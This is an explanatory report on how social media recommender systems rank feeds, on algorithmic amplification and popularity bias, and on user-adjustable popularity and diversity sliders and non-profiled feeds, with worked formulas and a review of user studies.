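# User-adjustable feed controls and non-profiled feeds as a remedy for algorithmic amplification

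## What decides what appears in a feed, and what could a user control change?

Social media and video platforms use software called recommender systems to choose which items each user sees, out of a very large stock, and in what order. Most of the large platforms rank by engagement, putting first whatever the user is most likely to click, watch, like, reply to or share. Critics have blamed such systems for radicalising Facebook users and for filling teenagers' TikTok feeds with videos about eating disorders (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022, *How Platform Recommenders Work*).

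One proposed remedy is to give users back some control over their feeds. The tools include sliders for popular or niche content, settings for topics and values, written instructions, and a feed that doesn't use a personal profile, which the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer. How much each tool can change depends on which stage of building the feed it affects.

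### From millions of posts to one list

Users of X, formerly Twitter, publish roughly 500 million posts a day, according to X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, but each person sees only a handful. X eliminates most posts when it gathers candidates for a feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) read the code X published in 2025 and report in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that X collects about 1,700 posts each time a user opens the For You feed. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 sources that look for posts by strangers that match the user's interests. Facebook similarly uses a lightweight model to narrow the posts of friends, groups and followed pages to about 500, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (2026).

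Heavier models then predict how the user will react to each candidate. According to X's description of its code, updated in May 2026, X estimates 15 probabilities per post, including the chances that the user will like, reply to or repost it, mute its author, report it, or linger on it ("dwell"). Unlike the other reactions, dwelling happens without a deliberate choice. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of such signals from Twitter's formula, arguing that they favour material people stare at but would never choose to share.

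A weighted sum turns the predictions into one score:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The system sorts the candidates by score and then applies some further rules. X lowers the scores of additional posts by an author who already appears in the list, and Meta avoids showing several videos in a row. Such rules have to come after scoring. X's model, for example, scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a post's score cannot reflect that the nine posts above it are about the same football match.

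X does not publish its current ranking weights, but Bekavac and Mayer report that in 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Under that rule, a hypothetical post A with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37. Post B, with a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, scores 0.05 + 0.54 = 0.59. B scores higher even though half as many people would like it, because one more viewer in a hundred would reply. Sorting posts by score then widens the gap. If ten other candidates score above B and twenty-five fall between the two, B ranks 11th and A ranks 37th. A person who reads twenty posts sees B but not A, so across a million such users with similar predictions, B gets a million views and A gets none.

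Position also matters among the posts people do see. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Saha and colleagues showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, the site's feed of trending posts. Each screenshot held ten posts, and the researchers rotated each post through all ten positions so that differences between the posts could not explain differences between positions. Participants picked one to three posts they wanted to read more about. A post's odds of being picked were about 40% lower in the lower half of the list than at the top. Prior interest in the topic raised the odds by about 40%, which is not enough to make up for a place in the lower half.

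Only 4.6% of the participants named position as a reason for their choices. Position influenced what they paid attention to, but it made no detectable difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found a post. The setting was artificial because participants had to choose from a static picture of ten posts. Real feeds don't end, and the experiment leaves out the posts that people never scroll far enough to see.

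### Amplification compared with what?

Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that content gets from ranking. "Extra" needs a point of comparison, and *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024), a lecture on how platforms allocate attention, calls the concept hard to pin down for exactly this reason. Researchers usually express it as a ratio:

amplification = (exposure in the ranked feed ÷ exposure in the baseline feed − 1) × 100%

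The best-known measurement of algorithmic amplification comes from Twitter, which kept a randomly chosen group, including nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on a reverse-chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared that group with users of the ranked feed. Zero amplification means that ranking made no difference. The paper found that in six of seven countries the mainstream right gained more from ranking than the mainstream left.

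The choice of baseline can change the size of the measured amplification and even its direction. Suppose a news outlet supplies 25% of the posts in someone's ranked feed, 20% of the posts from accounts that person follows, 1% of all posts on the platform, and 30% of the platform's list of most popular posts. The ranking increases the outlet's share by 25% compared with a chronological feed of followed accounts, and by 2,400% compared with a random draw from the whole platform. Compared with the most-popular list, it reduces the outlet's share by about 17%.

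None of these baselines is neutral. A simulation study, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), models a chronological feed as a random draw from followed accounts, with each account's exposure proportional to how much it posts. A chronological baseline therefore favours accounts that post more often. Its practical advantage is that platforms actually serve chronological feeds, so researchers can observe them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), for example, compares X's For You feed with its chronological Following feed.

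Other researchers compare different users' feeds. For the 2024 US presidential election, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) measured how often an author appeared in the feeds of left-leaning or right-leaning test accounts on X, relative to politically balanced ones. This comparison can show how far ranking follows a user's leaning, but it cannot detect a boost that is the same in every account's feed.

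### Popularity bias

Popularity bias is a form of amplification in which a recommender shows already popular items more often than users' tastes alone would justify. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) traces it to two causes. A small fraction of items attracts most of the clicks and ratings, and recommenders then show those items even more often than the data warrant. Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024), in *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*, cite a widely used dataset in which 3% of the items held a little over 20% of the ratings. When researchers ran different recommenders on it, the same 3% made up between 60% and 100% of the recommendations.

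The two causes reinforce each other. A popular item ranks high, so more people see it, and some of them click on it partly because of its position. Those clicks become training data, and the next predictions rank the item even higher. An item that few people have seen has no record to base a prediction on, so it stays where it is.

After some rounds of recommendation, an item's popularity is weak evidence of its quality. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, reports that it is still difficult to distinguish popularity an item earned from popularity the system produced. In an older experiment described by Chan and colleagues, Salganik and colleagues gave separate groups of listeners the same songs. When listeners could see download counts and live rankings, success became more unequal, and a song's quality only partly explained its success.

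The harm falls on users with unusual tastes and on creators. Ungruh and colleagues note that people who mostly listen to little-known music get recommendations more mainstream than their own listening history. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) adds that niche creators may leave a platform, or censor themselves and make what ranks well.

### Where a control can act

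Some controls, such as following, unfollowing, snoozing and blocking, change which posts are candidates for the feed. X removes posts by blocked accounts and posts containing a user's muted keywords before it scores anything. These filters are blunt but dependable, because a high score can't bring back an excluded post.

A user may also change which signals count while keeping the same recommender. *Our compliance with the Digital Services Act* (Moncrieff, 2023), a statement by one of TikTok's legal directors, describes a "Refresh" button that supplies a new set of popular videos, as if the user had just signed up.

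Controls over weighting change a post's final score without changing the predictions behind it. Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" temporarily raise or lower the score of a post and of others like it. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) describes an experimental news recommender with sliders for topics and political stance. The recommender scores each article by combining the predicted chance of an up-vote with how well the article matches the reader's settings. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes, among many other ideas, letting people write such preferences as instructions in ordinary sentences.

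It is hard to predict how much a change in a post's score will change the feed. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan warned that the subscribers' reach might have grown by less than two times or more than four, depending on the user and the tweet, because users and the ranking algorithm keep reacting to each other. For the same reason, a user who sets a slider to "twice as much" may get more or less than that.

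Controls over composition re-rank the list that a recommender has produced, using a further rule such as a guaranteed share of little-known items. They can only use items that the earlier steps have let through. To build lists of 25 songs, Ungruh and colleagues had their system produce 5,000 candidates per listener, because pilot tests showed that a smaller pool would not include enough obscure songs. Facebook scores about 500 posts and X gathers about 1,700. These numbers are not directly comparable, because music libraries differ from social feeds, but a slider for niche content will have little effect if the first step has already removed that content.

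The most far-reaching control decides whether the system uses personal data to predict the user's interests at all.

### Chronological, non-profiled and diverse feeds

EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits, interests or behaviour. A non-profiled feed selects and orders content without profiling. According to Bekavac and Mayer's summary, the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one such option. Platforms have chosen different ways to order these feeds.

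When a European user turns off personalisation on TikTok, the For You feed shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide instead of using the user's profile, and the Following feed becomes strictly chronological, according to Moncrieff. X says that its non-personalised feed is a chronological timeline of followed accounts, and that its Explore page has a tab of topics that are popular in a chosen place.

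A feed of the most popular items and a chronological feed can both work without profiling, but they should affect popularity bias quite differently. The popularity feed ranks items by all users' clicks instead of the individual's data, so the items with the most clicks reach everybody. A chronological feed shows a post to its author's followers whether or not anybody has liked it.

A feed of followed accounts need not be chronological, either. Late in 2025, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that the company's language model, Grok, now ranked the posts in the Following feed. Social Media Today reported that X had switched this on for all users of the latest version of the app, and that the ranking drew on their past interactions. Users can still choose chronological order. X's help page describes Following as reverse-chronological and recommends it to anyone who wants posts that are not personalised.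 Under the reported default, however, the feed is ranked and personalised, so researchers who use it as a baseline have to check which version their accounts receive.

Diversity describes how much the items in one list differ from each other, whatever method produced the list. A chronological feed from thirty accounts that support the same party has little diversity, while a heavily profiled feed can have a lot if a final rule spreads out the topics. A diverse list can also consist entirely of popular items, such as ten chart hits from ten genres.

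### Two claims to test

The case for feed controls assumes, first, that people will use them and will then see and do different things as a result. Two papers give reason to doubt this. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) finds solid evidence in earlier research that control raises satisfaction, but argues that most tools are designed for users who already know what to adjust. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which proposes letting users control their feeds through written requests, cites research showing that people rarely used buttons such as "See less often" and that the buttons often failed when they did.

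The other claim is that the altered feed does less harm, either to its reader or to the platform's public as a whole. Cheng and colleagues attribute polarisation, misinformation and incivility largely to design choices. They propose user control as part of the remedy, but they don't base the proposal on trials. Evidence for the behavioural claim does not settle this one. For example, if someone asks for more posts from one political camp and gets them, the control works, but the feed may well become more one-sided.

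## How does a popularity or diversity slider work?

A popularity slider sets how much a post's general popularity counts towards its place in the feed. A diversity slider sets how much a post's score drops if it resembles other posts in the list. Both usually take effect after a recommender has estimated how well each post suits the user, so neither turns a profiled feed into a non-profiled one.

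### Adding popularity to the score

The simplest popularity control adds one term to each post's score:

score = relevance + w × popularity

Relevance is the recommender's estimate of how well the post suits the user, and the user sets the weight w. A positive w favours popular posts, a negative w favours niche ones, and zero leaves the original order alone. Take three posts, with relevance and popularity both on a scale from 0 to 1:

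| Post | Relevance | Popularity | Score at w = −0.5 | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.425 | 0.90 | 1.375 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Order | | | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B |

At w = −0.5, the little-known post B moves to the top. Post A is far more popular than C and so takes a larger penalty, but it still ranks above C because its lead in relevance just outweighs the difference.

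Two posts change places at the weight where their scores are equal. For A and B, 0.90 + 0.95w = 0.80 + 0.20w gives w ≈ −0.13. B and C change places at w = 0.25, and A and C at about −0.57. Moving the slider between −0.13 and 0.25 doesn't change the order. Below −0.57 the order is B, C, A, and lowering the weight further doesn't change it. A real feed has many more candidates and therefore many more switching points, but they are still unevenly spaced.

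Designers also have to limit the slider's range, because as w grows, relevance matters less, until every user with the same candidates gets the same list of popular items.

Yilma, Hendrawan and colleagues (2025), in *ArtEx*, use this formula in an art recommender. They calculate relevance from a painting's similarity to the ones a user has rated, take popularity from public rankings of artworks, and let the user set the weight. Another method divides instead of adding. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, use it as a baseline for comparison:

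adjusted score = score ÷ (1 + α × popularity)

At α = 1, posts A, B and C score about 0.46, 0.67 and 0.44, so they rank in the same order as at w = −0.5. With α at zero or above, this version can only demote popular items, so it suits a control that runs from "normal" to "niche". It also requires positive scores, because dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer to zero, which would move a popular item up.

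The best-known popularity control appeared on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. In 2015 they tested an algorithm that let users adjust the popularity and recency of the films it recommended. According to F. Maxwell Harper, one of the researchers, users pressed a button to ask for "more popular" or "less popular" films. The list changed at once, so they could judge whether it was getting better or worse.

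In a weighted sum, a recency control is another term with its own weight, and each press of a button changes one weight by a fixed step. The size of the step matters because a small one may have no visible effect. If each press lowered w by 0.1 in the example above, the first press would leave the order unchanged and the second would put B on top, so someone who pressed once might reasonably think the button was broken.

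### What counts as popular?

Platforms record plays, likes or ratings, and they have to convert these counts into a popularity score. Researchers have used raw counts, logarithms, broad bins and percentiles. Consider three songs in a catalogue where half of all songs have at most 100 plays and 90% have at most 10,000:

| Plays | Share of the top song's plays | Logarithm, scaled to 1 | Percentile, scaled to 1 |
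|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At w = −0.5, the version based on raw counts takes half a point off the biggest hit and almost nothing off the other two songs, so it can suppress hits but hardly distinguishes an obscure song from a moderately successful one. Percentiles clearly separate those two, with penalties of 0.25 and 0.45, but they treat a song with 10,000 plays almost like one with a million. Logarithms fall in between. Bins such as "low", "medium" and "high" are easy to explain, but *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* points out that they hide every difference within a bin.

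How the platform scales play counts also affects whether a slider setting keeps its meaning over time, because counts grow as people use the platform. If all the counts double and the platform uses them unscaled, popularity weighs twice as much in the score even though the user hasn't touched the slider. With logarithms, doubling adds the same amount to every song's score, so the order stays the same. Dividing by the top song's plays also corrects for general growth, but a new hit with ten million plays would cut the popularity of the previous top song, with one million plays, from 1 to 0.1.

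Designers must also choose the period over which to measure popularity. New posts have had little time to become popular, so a "less popular" setting based on lifetime counts will favour some posts just because they are new. A separate recency control lets users correct for this. Counting only recent activity measures what is trending. FediAlgo, a customisable ranking tool for the social network Mastodon, has a slider for how strongly to favour trending posts, sliders for other features of a post, and a menu of ready-made settings.

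One weight cannot express every taste, whatever the measure. Some people like both famous songs and very obscure ones. A positive w gives them more famous songs and a negative w more obscure ones, but neither gives them more of both. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* therefore compares the whole distribution of song popularity in a listener's recommendations with the distribution in their history. If 80% of the songs in their history have fewer than 500 plays, about 80% of their recommendations should too, and the same should hold at every other level of popularity.

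### Trading relevance against repetition

A popularity control can score each post separately, but a diversity control has to take the rest of the list into account. The classic solution is maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) proposed for search engines in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. It builds the list one item at a time. At each step it picks the remaining item with the highest value of

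λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to any item already picked

At λ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary relevance ranking. At λ = 0 it ranks candidates only by how little they resemble the items already in the list. The candidates are still limited to what the search engine has retrieved, so a diversity slider at its maximum doesn't fill the list with random material.

Suppose a feed has four candidates. Two report the same football match, with relevance 0.90 and 0.85 and a similarity to each other of 0.9. The third, about a different match, has relevance 0.70 and a similarity of 0.5 to both match reports. The fourth is a recipe with relevance 0.60 and a similarity of 0.1 to each of the football posts. Set λ to 0.7. The first match report goes first, since there is nothing yet to repeat. The remaining three then score:

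- second report of the same match: 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325
- different match: 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.34
- recipe: 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39

The recipe takes second place, although it has the lowest relevance. The procedure then recalculates the penalties, but the scores of the two remaining football posts don't change because neither resembles the recipe more than it resembles the first report. The post about a different match comes third and the duplicate report last. At λ = 0.8, the duplicate would have scored 0.50 against 0.46 for each of the others and kept second place.

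Carbonell and Goldstein wanted users to set λ themselves, because some people want to focus on a narrow topic and others want an overview. They suggested starting a search with λ at about 0.3 to see the range of material available, then refining the query and raising λ to about 0.7.

The procedure is "greedy": it takes the best item at each step and never revises an earlier choice, so it is quick but may miss the best list overall. Yilma and colleagues instead score whole lists of paintings. Their diversity score adds up the square roots of the number of paintings from each genre. Four paintings from one genre score √4 = 2, while two from one genre and one each from two others score √2 + 1 + 1 ≈ 3.41. The square root makes each further painting from the same genre worth less than the one before. The user's slider, ξ, then sets the balance:

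list score = (1 − ξ) × total relevance + ξ × diversity score

If the single-genre list has a total relevance of 3.35 and the mixed list has 2.85, the mixed list scores higher overall once ξ exceeds about 0.26.

Meta uses a relative of maximal marginal relevance for Instagram notifications, which it describes in *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025). The system multiplies a notification's score by a penalty factor for each respect in which it resembles a recent one, such as the same author or the same type of product:

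final score = score × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

In the basic version, each p is 1 if the notification is too similar in that respect and 0 if it isn't. With a weight of 0.5 for authors and 0.3 for product types, a notification that repeats both keeps 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of its score. Instagram compares each notification with those the person has already received, whereas the football example compared posts within one list. A feed slider could work either way, but if it only compared posts within one list, it could show the same varied list every morning. Instagram's formula has all the parts of a user control, but Meta sets the weights.

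A diversity control can also be a switch. Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, built a film recommender with an ordinary mode and a diverse mode, which fills 60% of the list with films chosen to vary the genres and 40% with personalised picks. A switch is easier to understand than λ, but it leaves the designers to decide how much diversity is enough.

### Niche is not the same as diverse

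*Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska, 2024) defines an item's novelty as one minus the share of users who have interacted with it, and a list's novelty as the average novelty of its items. It defines a list's diversity as the average distance between all pairs of items in it.

One list might contain four lute recordings that 1%, 2%, 1% and 4% of users have played, with a distance of 0.1 between any two. Its novelty is 0.98 and its diversity is 0.1. Another might contain a chart single, a film trailer, a cup-final goal and a celebrity's recipe, which 60%, 50%, 70% and 60% of users have seen, with a distance of 0.9 between any two. Its novelty is 0.4 and its diversity is 0.9. Moving a popularity slider towards "niche" could replace the second list with four little-known lute recordings, while moving a diversity slider up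 could replace the lute recordings with four hits of different kinds.

Some commercial products have separate controls for these choices. According to YouTube, the radio builder in YouTube Music has one setting for how much variety the listener wants, another for familiar or new music, and a filter for popular songs. "New" here means new to the listener, so a new song may already be popular.

Diversity has several meanings, and a slider may improve one without the others. In *Looks Can Be Deceiving*, Dokoupil, Peska and Boratto (2023) measured the distance between two films by comparing who had rated them and how. On this measure, one of their algorithms had an average diversity of 0.988, compared with 0.876 for a recommender that used relevance alone. The share of genres covered was almost the same, at 0.482 and 0.484 respectively. The measure may partly explain this, because two obscure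 films with no raters in common count as far apart even if both are Westerns. A diversity slider that uses such a measure will therefore partly control popularity as well.

### One slider or several?

Before a system can combine relevance, novelty and diversity, it has to put them on comparable scales. In the 2024 study by Dokoupil and colleagues, recommendations based on relevance alone had an average estimated relevance of 1.54 and an average novelty of 0.972. Lists that balanced all three goals averaged 1.14 and 0.990, a difference of 0.4 in relevance but less than 0.02 in novelty. If the system had added the raw values with equal weights, relevance would have outweighed novelty so heavily that the novelty slider would have seemed to do nothing. Dokoupil and colleagues therefore replaced each value with its position in the distribution of values across all items, much like a percentile.

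Their sliders also had to add up to one, so raising one automatically lowered the others in proportion. Suppose someone starts with 0.50 for relevance and 0.25 each for novelty and diversity, then doubles diversity to 0.50. Relevance falls to 0.33 and novelty to 0.17. This makes the trade-off visible, but by lowering novelty, a person who wanted more variety has also asked, perhaps unintentionally, for better-known films.

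Moving one slider can also change the effect of another when the interface shows no link between them. In the combined formula of Yilma and colleagues, popularity is part of the score that the system multiplies by (1 − ξ). If the popularity weight is 0.5, raising the diversity slider from 0 to 0.4 cuts popularity's overall weight to 0.3. Popularity keeps the same weight relative to relevance but has less relative to diversity.

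More sliders let people make more precise requests, but also give them more to understand and more combinations to try. Yilma and colleagues built one version of their site with a popularity slider and a single diversity slider, and another that added separate sliders for technique, genre, country and period. A visitor to the second version could ask for landscapes from many countries but one century.

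Some combinations are also impossible. If a user asks for twenty very obscure posts on one topic and the candidate pool has only six, the system must either return a short list or relax the request. *Example-Driven Intent Synthesis for Constrained Data Bundle Retrieval* (2026) describes a tool for collecting text passages, with a slider that snaps to the nearest setting the available material can satisfy. A feed could do the same, but its candidates change every time it loads, so the possible settings would change too.

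### What does 0.4 mean?

A diversity setting of 0.4 doesn't have a clear meaning for users the way a €50 setting on a price slider does. Its effect depends on the formula, the scaling and the candidate items available that day, none of which the user can see. Dokoupil and colleagues argue that people can judge such a value only by comparing it with their previous setting or with the weights of the other criteria.

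They tested interfaces built on both comparisons with 121 people, at least 30 for each design. Over six rounds, participants saw film recommendations, picked the ones they would consider watching that night, and adjusted the weights for relevance, diversity and novelty. The first group used three linked sliders. The second group's sliders looked identical, but the system silently raised the weight of relevance by half before rebalancing all three. The team added this version because users in the 2023 study had asked for more novelty and diversity than they went on to choose.

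The third group adjusted each criterion relative to last time instead of setting it on a scale. They chose "less", "slightly less", "same", "slightly more" or "more", and the system multiplied the old weight by 1/2, 2/3, 1, 3/2 or 2. Choosing "more" and then "less" returns a weight to where it started, and choosing "more" for everything changes nothing, because only the proportions between weights matter. Multiplying by these factors can't turn a negative weight into a positive one, so a popularity control that runs from niche to popular would need steps that add and subtract.

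The fourth group distributed virtual coins among the criteria, much as players of role-playing games assign points to their characters' skills. They started with ten coins and received four more each round. Each new set of four had less effect than the one before, because its share of the total fell from 29% for the first set to 13% for the last. Participants could also move old coins to another criterion, but the design encouraged small changes.

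Participants picked 31–32% of the recommended films with either kind of slider, 31% with the relative options, and 25% with the coins. People who used coins had given relevance a lower weight, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. On a scale from −2 to 2, users rated the clarity of the three criteria at 1.0 with the relative options and 0.3 with the ordinary sliders. They also found the purpose of the relative options easier to understand.

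The researchers tentatively recommend the relative options. The evidence for them is modest. People who used them were no more satisfied overall than people who used ordinary sliders (0.7 against 0.9), and the groups were too small to reveal slight differences. The study also can't show whether the options helped because they referred to the previous list, because there were only five, or because of how they looked.

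The wording of the labels matters too. The MovieLens experiment also used relative buttons, but Dokoupil and colleagues report that the labels were deliberately neutral, "left" and "right", and that users complained about ease of use. With plain labels such as "more popular", people can see which way they are adjusting their recommendations, though not by how much.

Another approach bases the slider's midpoint on examples that users supply of what they want. In the text-collecting tool, the system works out which settings fit those examples and places them at the midpoint, so moving the slider right means "more of this than in my examples". In a feed, the midpoint could be the popularity of the posts a person has saved.

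All these designs still require users to know what to adjust. For those who don't, *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* proposes that the system start the interaction.

### Keeping a setting or learning it again

A preference for obscure music may last for years or only until friends visit. *Blended Recommending* (Loepp, Herrmanny and Ziegler, 2015) describes a film recommender that uses only choices made in the current session, with no stored profile. Users pick criteria such as a genre, an actor or a film they like, weight each with its own slider, and see the list change at once, but they have to start again each session. YouTube Music's radio builder attaches the settings to a particular station, so a listener can keep one station for obscure records and another for hits.

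Systems can also estimate a setting from behaviour. In the 2023 study, Dokoupil and colleagues calculated how novel and diverse each participant's initial film choices were compared with all the films on display. These scores set the sliders' starting positions, which participants could then change.

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, whose authors include researchers at Amazon Music, replaces the manual setting with an automatic adjustment. The method calculates what share of a user's own history is less popular than the median item in their recommendations. A share of 50% is a perfect match. At 80%, the recommendations are too popular for this user, so the system shifts them towards niche items; at 20%, it shifts them towards more popular ones.

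To make the shift, the researchers feed the recommender artificial histories made up only of popular items or only of niche ones, and compare the model's internal activity in the two cases. They then move the model's representation of each user along the direction of that difference, by an amount that depends on the estimated mismatch. Ahmadov and Mansoury use a similar contrast to find individual units inside a model that respond to popular or niche items, then turn the popular-item units down and the niche-item units up. Because both methods act before the model scores the items, they can bring in items that would never have reached a list for re-ranking. A slider could control the strength of the adjustment, but in both papers the researchers set it themselves and tested the results on recorded data.

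Tests of the Amazon Music method also show why a control should work in both directions. On three of the four datasets, which covered films and beers, the unadjusted recommender tended to suggest items less popular than those in users' histories. A control that always pushed towards niche items would have made this mismatch worse.

A system that learns from behaviour saves users effort, but popularity bias has already shaped their histories, so matching those histories will preserve the bias. Someone who wants to change a habit needs a setting that later clicks don't overwrite.

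## Do people use popularity and diversity controls, and do they then consume differently?

In experiments, many people try a popularity or diversity control a few times and then leave it alone. Some like their recommendations better afterwards. There is little evidence that the controls lead people to watch, read or listen to less popular or more varied things, partly because few researchers have measured this.

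A control can change how people use the site's settings, how satisfied they are, which list they see, and what they consume. Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others. For example, someone might set a film site to "less popular" and enjoy browsing the obscure titles, but still watch a blockbuster.

In early work on MovieLens, users of the 2015 popularity and recency buttons judged the adjusted lists much better than the original ones. Their preferred settings differed, so no single setting would have suited everybody. But people may favour a list partly because they shaped it themselves, and the work didn't show which films users went on to watch.

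### How many people use the controls

MovieLens also provides some of the best figures on uptake. From November 2014 to March 2015, the site let existing users choose among four recommendation algorithms (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, 2015). It randomly assigned each of 3,005 users to one of three of the four and showed them a notice about the new switch. The algorithms had names from role-playing games, such as "Wizard" and "Peasant", and very short descriptions.

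In the experiment, 748 users (24.9%) changed algorithm at least once. Half of them made three changes or fewer, and 63% did all their switching in a single session. In the end, 539 people settled on a different algorithm from the one they started with, which is 72% of those who tried switching but only 18% of all users.

These users were unusually committed. Half had held their accounts for more than four and a half years, and the median user had rated 354 films. On a general-purpose platform, therefore, probably fewer than a quarter of people would try a similar switch.

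People used a diversity slider on the same site even less. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) ran a six-week experiment with 1,859 active users in late 2022, reported in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*. One group kept the existing home page, another got an extra row of deliberately varied recommendations, and a third got a similar row plus a slider with five levels of diversity.

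The 623 people with the slider used it an average of about 0.8 times. It was one click away from the home page, which may have discouraged some people from using it. It also returned to the middle level at every new login, so anyone who always wanted the broadest list had to set it again each time, and even a few such people would have raised the average.

Yilma and colleagues found large differences in how often people used sliders in their art recommender. They paid 151 crowdworkers to choose ten prints for a personal collection and gave 112 of them sliders. Of those 112, 34 moved a slider once or not at all, 42 moved one two to five times, and 36 moved one more than five times. All of them were using the site for the first time and had just seen a tutorial, so these counts are a poor measure of everyday use.

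People also moved the popularity slider less when they had more diversity sliders. They moved it 2.4 times on average with one diversity slider and 1.1 times with five.

The film and television recommender built by Slokom and Bellogin ran for 53 days in early 2026. Its 22 participants changed their settings 248 times, or about eleven times each. This apparently much heavier use is little evidence of how often people switched to the diverse mode, because the settings panel also covered the display, explanations and feedback features.

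### Do people like the results?

Before their experiment, Sun and colleagues interviewed 17 MovieLens users. Of the 16 who discussed narrow recommendations, 12 had at some point felt that theirs were too narrow. But 6 of the 10 who gave an opinion about narrowness were neutral, saying that narrow and broad recommendations are useful at different times. Almost half of the interviewees liked the idea of a separate row of broad recommendations, and a slider was also popular.

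In the survey after the experiment, people with the slider rated their satisfaction about 3.5 out of 5, slightly below those who had only the varied row and slightly above those with no new interface. The row also scored higher than the slider in a statistical model of the answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that people preferred to receive a varied list directly instead of working out the right setting themselves. The differences were small, though, and only 219 people answered.

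Control also had a drawback in the news experiment reported in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* In late 2021, 102 Americans each voted on 30 political articles, and half of them could adjust sliders for topics and political stance. The people with sliders felt better informed about how news recommenders work but enjoyed the experience less. The researchers suggest this may have been because the interface took more effort or because it led people to articles they found less agreeable.

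The other studies provide less evidence about satisfaction. Slokom and Bellogin's participants gave an average rating of 3.93 out of 5, but the study had no comparison group without controls. Yilma and colleagues asked about satisfaction in a questionnaire but don't report the answers.

### Does the list change?

Choosing a different setting can change a list considerably. When Ekstrand and colleagues ran three of the MovieLens algorithms on the same users' histories, the three lists of 24 films contained an average of 54 different titles out of a possible 72. In the later experiment, the slider's lowest level drew from 5 of 24 clusters of similar films, the middle level from 15, and the highest from all 24. People who never moved the slider got the middle level.

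Users don't necessarily choose more variety, however. In the news experiment, the sliders helped people whose recommendations started out fairly partisan move towards the centre. The average extremeness of their top 200 articles fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 2 (extreme), while it changed little for similar people without sliders. Among people who started with the least extreme lists, extremeness rose slightly with sliders and fell slightly without them.

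The diversity of political stances fell in both groups, by 0.17 with the sliders and 0.16 without them on a scale from 0 to 1. A list can become both less extreme and less diverse if someone replaces a mixture of left-wing and right-wing articles with centrist ones. The experiment can't show how many people would seek out the sliders, because the system took participants to them after every five articles.

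### Do people consume different things?

Sun and colleagues came closest to answering this question, because they tracked the diversity of the films people rated during the experiment and for three months afterwards. They also divided users by whether their past ratings were more or less varied than the median. These are the averages during the six weeks:

| Past ratings | Interface | Slider uses | Logins per month | Diversity of films rated | Films added to wishlist per session |
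|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied | Unchanged | – | 10.6 | 0.346 | 1.03 |
| More varied | Varied row | – | 11.2 | 0.344 | 0.79 |
| More varied | Row and slider | 0.93 | 11.6 | 0.364 | 0.69 |
| Less varied | Unchanged | – | 5.7 | 0.365 | 0.56 |
| Less varied | Varied row | – | 7.0 | 0.380 | 0.68 |
| Less varied | Row and slider | 0.67 | 8.3 | 0.344 | 0.54 |

Ratings were slightly more diverse with the slider than on the unchanged page in one half of the sample, and slightly less diverse in the other. The researchers report no significant effect in either half. A small effect could easily have gone undetected because many people rated only a handful of films. The measure may also be unreliable, since people with less varied histories rated slightly more varied films on the unchanged page than the others did.

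The clearest effect was that people whose past film choices were less varied logged in more often when they had the slider, and the difference persisted for three months after the researchers removed it. But the row without a slider had almost the same lasting effect, and people rarely moved the slider, so the varied list or the novelty of the feature is a more likely cause than the control. Among people whose past choices were more varied, those with the slider added fewer films to their wishlists than those without it. The study made many comparisons, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance.

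Even a clear change in ratings wouldn't prove that viewing had changed, because MovieLens doesn't show films and people can rate something they saw years ago. Ekstrand and colleagues measured return visits instead, and found that 83% of people who switched algorithms came back at least a week later, compared with 55% of those who didn't switch. They note that this may be because keen users are more likely to try a new feature. Among people who never switched, their assigned algorithm made no difference to whether they returned.

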